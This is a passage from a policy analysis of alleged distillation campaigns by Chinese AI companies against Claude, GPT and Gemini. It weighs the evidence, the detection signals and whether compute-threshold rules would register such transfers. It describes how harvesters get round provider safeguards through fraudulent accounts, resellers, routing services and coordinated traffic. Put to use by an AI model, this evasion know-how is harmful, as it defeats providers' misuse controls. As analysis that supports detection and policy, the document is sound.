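DeepSeek's campaign was far smaller, at a little over 150,000 exchanges, but it used several forms of distillation described earlier. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide for use in reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. This reconstructed reasoning may differ from the model's original reasoning, but it can still be useful, since the student models in *TraceForge* learned well from reasoning that a different model had written afterwards. Other queries asked for acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions,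 such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

OpenAI had accused DeepSeek eleven days earlier, in a memo to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. The News reports that OpenAI had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" reaching its models through third-party services that hid the source of the requests. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

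Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people thought to be connected with DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. By early 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

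Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. CNAS notes that Google did not explicitly identify who was behind it.

### Alibaba and the size of the campaigns

Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter of 10 June 2026 to two members of the Senate Banking Committee. The Standard's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The queries targeted agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

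One answer can be a sentence or a long program, so the number of exchanges doesn't show how much text a customer collected. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, an average of roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The last column of the table applies this average to each campaign.

| Accused developer | Accuser | Exchanges | Rough number of tokens |
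|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 13 million | 120 to 325 billion |
| Not named | Google, February 2026 | Over 100,000 | 1 to 2.5 billion |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | 270 to 720 billion |

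CNAS compares the February total with the data DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of R1, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. It argues that the harvested text would be orders of magnitude larger even if split among the three companies. An equal third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. But the companies' shares were very unequal. The comparison holds for MiniMax and Moonshot, though DeepSeek's own share was probably smaller than the R1 dataset.

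These figures cover only what Anthropic and Google caught and chose to publish. CNAS expects the true volume to be far larger, which is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can estimate by how much. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July 2026 that the company was closing "millions of accounts per week" that helped distillation. The February disclosure had counted 24,000 accounts in total. Harvesting may have grown enormously between February and July, or Anthropic may have begun to count every account of a suspect reseller, including those that ordinary customers used.

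### How customers gained access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Customers there can turn to resellers, which hold many accounts and pass on queries for a fee. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed harvesting queries with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

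Harvesting can also go through cloud platforms that resell models. CNAS points out that if a customer queries GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each company sees only part of the customer's activity. Routing services such as OpenRouter give application developers a single connection to many companies' models, so they can choose the cheapest or switch when one fails. These services can use their own credentials with the model provider, which then sees the service's account instead of the customer's.

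In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies describe all of these routes and add that Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. A subscription usually costs a fixed amount per month, so a heavy user pays less per answer than an API customer who pays by the token.

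Each intermediary separates the account holder from the company that wants the answers, so a model provider can close thousands of fraudulent accounts without learning who was behind them. The provider may also overcount a campaign's exchanges, since some that passed through a shared reseller could belong to somebody else.

### Signals in API traffic

The content of a single query rarely reveals harvesting. Anthropic gives a typical example, a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

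Nor do individual accounts need to be unusually busy. Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days, so the average account sent about

28,800,000 ÷ (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 queries a day,

which is no more than an office worker might send. An average conceals a lot of variation, but it shows why a provider has to compare accounts with one another. Together, the 25,000 accounts sent 640,000 queries a day.

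CNAS sorts the useful signals into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds and pays for the account, where the connection comes from, and how the customer behaves over time. Anthropic used all four. DeepSeek's accounts followed identical patterns, shared payment methods and sent queries in coordinated bursts, which suggested that software was splitting one workload among them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises further checks recommended by the American agencies, including watching for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and single subscriptions that consume as much as a whole company.

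Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A customer-service system runs day and night, a research group may send thousands of nearly identical prompts to test a model, and the branches of one company may pay with the same card. Several signs together are much stronger evidence that the accounts belong to a single operation, but its purpose is less certain because the provider cannot see whether the customer trains a model on the answers.

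Identifying the company behind the accounts takes different evidence. Anthropic says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a query. Metadata in the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expresses high confidence in all three attributions. Its account is specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic has not published the records outsiders would need to check the matches.

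Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in these accusations. The accused companies are its competitors, and its June letter asked Congress to penalise them and to close loopholes in the chip controls. This is a reason to seek independent confirmation, but not to assume that the campaigns never happened. OpenAI's separate accusation against DeepSeek gives Anthropic's claims some support. The government's warning may be weaker support than it seems, because Anthropic shares its technical indicators with the authorities and the agencies could have relied on them.

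### Who made the discoveries

The companies that serve the models found the campaigns with published figures in API traffic. Although Microsoft also rents out chips, its researchers' 2024 observation concerned data leaving through OpenAI's API. Journalists and researchers found other cases by reading Chinese publications or by questioning finished models.

No accuser has said that a compute provider's records of rented chips revealed a harvesting campaign. The closest case is from July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in a White House statement that Moonshot had distilled a Claude model and had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. He did not reveal the source of either claim. Even if the claim about the chips came from a data centre's records, those records would show where Moonshot had computing power but would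 not identify the model whose answers it trained on.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kratsios's statement concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot had unveiled on 16 July. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied the accusation and credited its own innovations.

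The timing gives some reason for doubt. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, notes that some industry experts questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, since the two models came out so close together. Fable 5 was new in June, and it was unavailable for part of the time before K3's launch because Anthropic had disabled it worldwide after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said, without offering proof, that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May.

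Even if access was brief, Fable's answers could have improved K3 in its final weeks of training, even if most of its capabilities came from elsewhere. Developers add much of their post-training data late, and MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its queries to a new model.

The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This repeated pattern is better evidence than the single screenshot that had circulated on social media. It suggests that Claude's text entered K3's training data, but that text could have come from an older Claude model instead of Fable, for instance through the campaign that Anthropic had described in February.

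Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the government's claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The objection about evidence is fair, since Kratsios published no evidence. But K3's innovations don't refute the claim, because a model with real innovations can also be trained on a competitor's answers.

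### The agencies' September warning

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the accusation about K3 and extended it to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and they list the American models each company used. StepFun, for example, allegedly used several Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model.

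The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes two that were not available in that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Only the older GPT-4 models on the list were available when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which could explain some of the other names.

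The warning also mixes harvesting with other activities. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and analyse software for internal projects. This may have violated Anthropic's restrictions, but getting help with code does not by itself mean training a model on the answers.

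These mistakes make the warning unreliable about which model was used to train which, but they don't refute its general charge, which agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI had reported. Its strongest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development, is based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much their models gained.

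DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba had declined to comment on Anthropic's letter in June, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the day after the warning. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates its statement, which rejects the charge as baseless and describes distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide. The ministry accused Washington of double standards, saying that American developers have distilled Chinese models too. Elon Musk has also admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI trained models on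 OpenAI's outputs, as Engadget notes. These examples weaken any claim that only Chinese companies use distillation. The ministry's comparison does not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts, however, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone can query those without an account.

### What Chinese documents show

Some evidence comes from Chinese developers and researchers themselves. In November 2026 Reuters published a review, carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, of over 300 documents from China, including research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government policies. Reuters also spoke to people familiar with Chinese developers' work and with talks between the two governments.

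Chinese researchers have openly described using American models to produce training data. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to produce such plans.

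Reuters concludes that distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team with limited computing power can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times. Government policies encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not direct companies to distil American models.

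An earlier Reuters review, published in July, covered more than 80 papers and patents with links to the Chinese military. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters found about two dozen more in the literature. In one case described by Military Times, researchers from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. In another, researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to generate data for a model that classifies social media posts. Some of the other papers concern shrinking an image-recognition model to fit on a drone, which is also distillation but does not require an American teacher model.

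Such documents are good evidence that particular researchers used particular models, because the researchers had little reason to invent this. They also identify the student model, which API records cannot do. But researchers choose what they publish, and a company has strong reason to leave an unauthorised campaign out of its papers. The reviews also did not select documents at random, so the number of documents cannot show what share of Chinese developers rely on answers from American models.

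The published projects are small as well. The Shanghai dataset contains about as many examples as Alibaba's alleged campaign collected in 25 minutes. Most of the named teacher models were well behind the best American models by 2026. The papers also don't show whether the researchers broke any rules, since OpenAI restricts using its outputs to develop competing models but allows exceptions.

Some Chinese developers also appear unsure where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of outputs begins, and Reuters reports that they have asked their industry regulator. When American officials raised the subject at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

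### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. At the July event, Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months, about twice as long, if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. Seth reports no calculation behind this estimate, and making one would be hard without knowing how the Chinese models would have performed if they had not used distillation.

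Measurements of the gap between Chinese and closed models can't provide that missing comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Harvesting increased during this period, but Chinese developers were also improving their own methods. Two people familiar with their work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

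CNAS argues that harvesting benefits the companies because they compete fiercely and have spent heavily on it, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it brought them nothing. CNAS adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and that China has few suppliers of expert-written training data, which could leave its developers dependent on answers from American models. This is a good argument that harvesting helps, but it does not show that harvesting is decisive, because a company would also do it for a modest benefit if the answers cost less than producing similar data itself.

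In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions against the accused companies but concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed". They note that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training and do not always improve the result, and that Chinese companies also make advances of their own. A reader objected that the article treats distillation as a grave threat while admitting in a single sentence that nobody knows its effect. Wildeford and Bearman's case depends less on that effect than the reader assumed, since they argue that harvesting costs so little that even a moderate gain would make it worthwhile.

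The volume of harvested text cannot settle the dispute either. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 carefully chosen examples improved a student model about as much as 59,000. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have been enough to teach its models a useful skill. Much of MiniMax's far larger collection may have added little, and only the companies know which answers they kept for training.

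## Would a cloud duty register the transfer?

A duty on companies that rent out chips would probably miss a transfer of abilities through an API. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Buying answers through an API is not renting chips, so the purchase triggers no duty.
2. Training a student model on the answers takes far too few operations to reach a reporting threshold.
3. The developer can do this training on chips that no duty covers.
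4. Even if a compute provider reported the training, its report would not name the model that wrote the data.

A regulator could notice the transfer either when the developer buys the answers or when it trains a model on them. Anyone arguing that a cloud duty would miss the transfer therefore has to show that the purchase goes unrecorded, and that the training either goes unrecorded too or is reported without mention of the teacher model.

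### Buying answers is not renting chips

The January 2024 proposal covers services on which customers can run their own software, and API customers cannot do that. The 2026 licence rule is less clear, because the Bureau of Industry and Security might treat selling answers to a Chinese company as "providing" it with a model. Even on that reading, few harvesting campaigns would lead to a licence application, because a provider will not apply for a licence to serve a Chinese customer it doesn't know it has. Anthropic does not knowingly sell to Chinese companies, and it says the ones it accused used fraudulent accounts.

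A better objection is that harvesters also rent machines. Alibaba's alleged campaign sent 640,000 queries a day. If the software that sent them ran on an American cloud company's servers, the proposed identity check would apply, because the check has no minimum size. An investigator with a network address from Anthropic's logs could then ask the cloud company for the customer's verified name.

That would help an investigation already under way, but the check would not alert anyone to the harvesting, because sending text queries takes only a few cheap servers.

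### The size of the training job

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure counted 16 million exchanges. Assume that a single developer collected all of them, that each contains 5,000 tokens, and that the student trains once on every token. Assume also that the student uses 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek's V3 does. By the rule of thumb, the training takes

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^7 × 5,000) ≈ 1.8 × 10^22 operations,

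or about 1/5,600 of 10^26.

It takes at least 758 H100s to exceed the 2026 licence threshold. Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would finish in about 16 hours. A developer that rented only 700 would not need a licence and would finish in less than 18 hours. The same 758 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

The true values could be quite different, so the table varies them.

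| Assumptions | Training tokens | Student's active parameters | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges only, 5,000 tokens each | 750 million | 37 billion | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1/600,000 | 9 minutes |
| Base case | 80 billion | 37 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1/5,600 | 16 hours |
| 16 million exchanges, 25,000 tokens each | 400 billion | 37 billion | 8.9 × 10^22 | 1/1,100 | 3.4 days |
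| The same data, larger student | 400 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1/420 | 9 days |
| 200 million exchanges, 25,000 tokens each | 5 trillion | 100 billion | 3 × 10^24 | 1/33 | 116 days |

The last row is deliberately extreme. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic has linked almost 200 million exchanges to suspected harvesting, possibly by several companies. In this row, one developer collects them all and the answers are very long, yet the training still falls well short of the threshold. With the smaller student and 5,000-token exchanges, a developer would need 90 billion exchanges to reach it.

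Lowering the threshold enough to catch the base case would also catch almost every developer. In an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) estimates the training computation of eight small models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Training each one took at least four times as many operations as the base case.

### The rest of the student's training

The strongest objection to this calculation is that it covers only one stage of training. A student model must be pre-trained before it can learn much from a teacher, and most developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. Pre-training the 37-billion-parameter student on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B, would take about 8 × 10^24 operations, 450 times as many as the base case.

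Reinforcement learning could add much more. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took a fifth as many operations as the pre-training of its base model. The same proportion would bring this student's total to 9.6 × 10^24 operations.

This is still less than a tenth of 10^26. With 36 trillion tokens, pre-training alone would cross the threshold only if the model had more than 460 billion active parameters. Some developers will build models that large, and a compute provider under a reporting duty would then have to give the government the developer's name, its chips and the dates of the run. A government would want this information, but the provider would file the same report if the developer had never bought any answers through another model's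 API. The report would therefore not show whether a transfer had taken place.

Successful distillation also makes a report less likely, because a developer that replaces some of its own training with a competitor's answers needs less computation to reach a given level of ability, which puts it further below the threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. The saving is probably smaller for a general-purpose model, since abilities not covered by the training examples transfer poorly.

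### Whose account shows the teacher's computation

Epoch AI distinguishes three amounts of computation in distillation: training the teacher, running it to produce examples, and training the student on them. Most rules count only the student's training, although the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn.

Running the teacher can take more operations than training the student. Inference uses about 2 operations per parameter per token and training uses 6, so the two amounts are equal when the teacher has three times as many active parameters as the student. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. If a model of that size wrote the 80 billion tokens in the base case, it would perform

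2 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^10) ≈ 7.2 × 10^22 operations,

four times as many as the student's training. This slightly overstates the work of writing answers, because some of the tokens belong to the customer's questions, but the model has to process those too.

None of this computation appears on the harvester's account with a compute provider. If Anthropic runs Claude on rented chips, the chips' owner records the work as Anthropic's inference, mixed with all other customers' queries. If a cloud company resells Claude, the work runs on machines the company assigned to its own service. The harvester receives a bill for tokens or pays a reseller, and its own compute provider sees only the student's training.

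The teacher's original training is even harder to assign. It happened months earlier on the developer's account, and the finished model has since served millions of people, so there is no obvious formula for calculating one customer's share.

If the teacher is an open-weight model, a developer can download the weights and run the model in its own cloud account to generate examples. The compute provider could then count all the operations involved, although they would look like ordinary inference followed by ordinary training.

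### Chips that no duty covers

Under the American rules, a developer could run a 16-hour training job without a report or a licence on chips it already owns, in a Chinese company's cloud, or in a foreign data centre below the licence threshold. It could also use chips in the United States, because the licence rule doesn't cover them and the proposal to require reports on their use remains unfinished.

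The chips need not be the newest, either. Gupta and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, point out in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with American export controls. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. He thinks China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. But a shortage that delays a run of 10^25 operations need not prevent one hundreds of times smaller.

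Anthropic argued in its February disclosure that export controls limit distillation as well as direct training, because extracting capabilities at scale "requires access to advanced chips". *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, accepts this claim and concludes that the controls can directly limit how much harvesting a company does. It also acknowledges that distillation lets companies partly circumvent the controls.

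Neither gives a calculation, and the claim is doubtful for the harvesting itself. The model provider's chips process the queries, so the harvester needs only ordinary servers to send them and disks to store the answers. Fine-tuning on the answers takes more computing power, but a modest cluster is enough in the base case.

Anthropic's claim is stronger for reinforcement learning. It reports that some harvesters want tens of thousands of distinct tasks for a student to practise on, instead of answers to imitate. Suppose a developer buys 50,000 tasks, and its student attempts each one 64 times in each of ten rounds, writes 20,000 tokens per attempt and trains on all of them. The total is 640 billion tokens. At 8 operations per parameter per token, generating and training on them takes about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, nearly 11 times the base case, or about a week on 758 H100s. In practice it would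 take longer, since chips usually run at a lower share of their peak speed when generating text.

Purchased tasks are therefore more useful to a developer with plenty of chips. So are harvested answers, because a developer with more computing power can build a better base model and test more ways of mixing the harvested text into its training. Chip controls thus limit what a company can gain from distillation, even though they hardly limit the distillation step itself. Anthropic has long supported export controls and had an interest in showing that harvesting strengthens the case for them, but this version of its argument does not depend on trusting the company.

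### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

News reports from November 2026 give a rough idea of how much each constraint matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American developers' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on overseas computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

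People who spoke to the newspaper's source say Moonshot's problem is mainly access to chips. The company usually puts out a major release about every six months, and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. GSMinfo adds that Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could be delayed until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for capacity in Europe, where a large rental would also need a licence.

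GSMinfo reports that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as teachers after answers from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to get. If anyone can download those Meta models, Moonshot can run them on its own or rented chips, and no model provider will have a record of the queries.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation have a more immediate effect than limits on remote computing, because they interfere with post-training for intermediate releases. Limits on remote computing, he said, mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. This fits the calculations above, in which training on harvested answers takes a few hours or days and pre-training takes hundreds of times as many operations.

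The reports are weak evidence, however, because they rest on a few anonymous sources, and a company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame Washington or its competitors. The delay from the chip rule was only a forecast, since the rule had been in force for a week when the story appeared. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and credited the improvement to a new design. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3, although its reported search for other teacher models suggests that it values their answers.

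If the reports are right, a measure that model providers took themselves has already slowed Z.AI. The chip rule may slow both companies more in the long run, but it would do so by limiting how much they can train, whether or not they used a competitor's answers.

### A report would not name the teacher

Even if a student's training exceeded a threshold on chips that a reporting duty covered, the form in the January 2024 proposal has no specific question about who or what wrote the training data, although Commerce could easily add one.

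A truthful answer would be harder to get, because the provider cannot read the customer's files and would have to pass on whatever the customer told it. A developer that had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the data would have little reason to declare it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the same weakness in existing rules. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported figures from developers, and none has an independent technical way to check whether a developer used distillation to stay below a threshold.

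A question on the form could still be useful, because a false answer might expose the customer to penalties that violating a company's terms of service does not carry. If a model provider later traced a harvesting campaign to the customer, or an employee came forward, investigators could compare that evidence with the customer's answer. The report could support a case but would rarely start one, because the evidence of harvesting would have to come from somewhere else.

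### Rules that count synthetic data or distillation

European law counts more of the computation than the American proposals do. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks, if training took more than 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers must count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even examples they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

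Harvested answers would usually fall under this rule, because they are synthetic and the harvester keeps them private. The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the teacher. They also exclude publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer that trained on Claude's answers from a public website would not have to count the computation used to generate them.

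The wider count makes little difference to the total. In the example above, pre-training and reinforcement learning took 9.6 × 10^24 operations. Adding the teacher's 7.2 × 10^22 and the student's 1.8 × 10^22 raises the total by less than 1%, to about 9.7 × 10^24. Counting the operations for the harvested data would push a model over 10^25 only if it was already within 1% of that threshold.

The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in a developer's estimate. For this student, that is about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, more than 30 times the contribution of the harvested data. A harvester would struggle to estimate that contribution because it doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has. The European duty falls on the developer, so compute providers don't have to report the synthetic data either.

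New York briefly had a law that mentioned distillation. The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. It also covered models derived from these through "knowledge distillation", but only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

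This would have covered a closed model's answers as well as its weights, but the cost condition would have excluded most harvesting. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, the base case costs about $25,000 and the extreme case in the table only $4.2 million. The result could change if the price of the answers counted as a cost of computation. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 80 billion tokens would cost $1.2 million and 400 billion $6 million.

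Hochul signed an amended act on 27 March 2026 that removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million condition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses nearly the same definition as California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so post-training can push a model over the threshold, as Cooley points out. Training on harvested answers would count as fine-tuning, but it would add very little to the total, and the definition does not mention the teacher's computation.

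### Leading models below 10^26

A threshold of 10^26 operations misses many leading models, whether or not their developers use a competitor's answers. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The forum user backslashN adds that the figures include post-training, citing a later clarification on social media.

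Under the revoked Order 14110, a compute provider might not have had to report the training of most of these models even if a foreign company had developed them. New York's distillation clause would have had the same gap, because it covered a student model only if its teacher was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded that threshold, and perhaps Opus 5.5 did too.

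Kaplan made the disclosure while discussing a different measure, pre-training loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use it to set shared limits on progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but objects that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

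A threshold based only on pre-training computation, which Commerce once considered, would have a similar fault. Epoch AI says that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training computation when European legislators drafted the AI Act, so it mattered little whether a rule counted the rest. Post-training has since grown quickly, and a given amount of computation often improves a model more there than in pre-training. Epoch AI believes, for example, that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra computation. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o 48%, although o1 also had more time to reason about each question.

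On LessWrong, backslashN concluded that Kaplan's disclosure was "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since developers might soon be able to train dangerous models on unmonitored clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. He supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods cut the requirement by a factor of three. A developer would then still need 10^26 to match it. His figures are guesses, but the same reasoning shows the problem with a fixed legal threshold. Another threefold improvement would lower the requirement to about 3 × 10^25, and the threshold would stay the same unless someone changed it.

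Gupta and Reddie argue more generally that American policy treats training computation as a measure of danger, even though small specialised systems can also have military uses. Ukraine's forces, for example, use models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. This is a good reason not to rely on a threshold alone, but defenders of thresholds rarely propose doing so. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely, and recommend updating them and combining them with other measures. Epoch AI similarly defends training computation as a way to identify models that deserve scrutiny.

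A threshold can do that only if most of the important models exceed it. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover many of them again, including students with extensive pre-training of their own. It would not reveal which of them had learned from a competitor's answers, because the base case would still be 560 times too small.

### One cloud company on both sides

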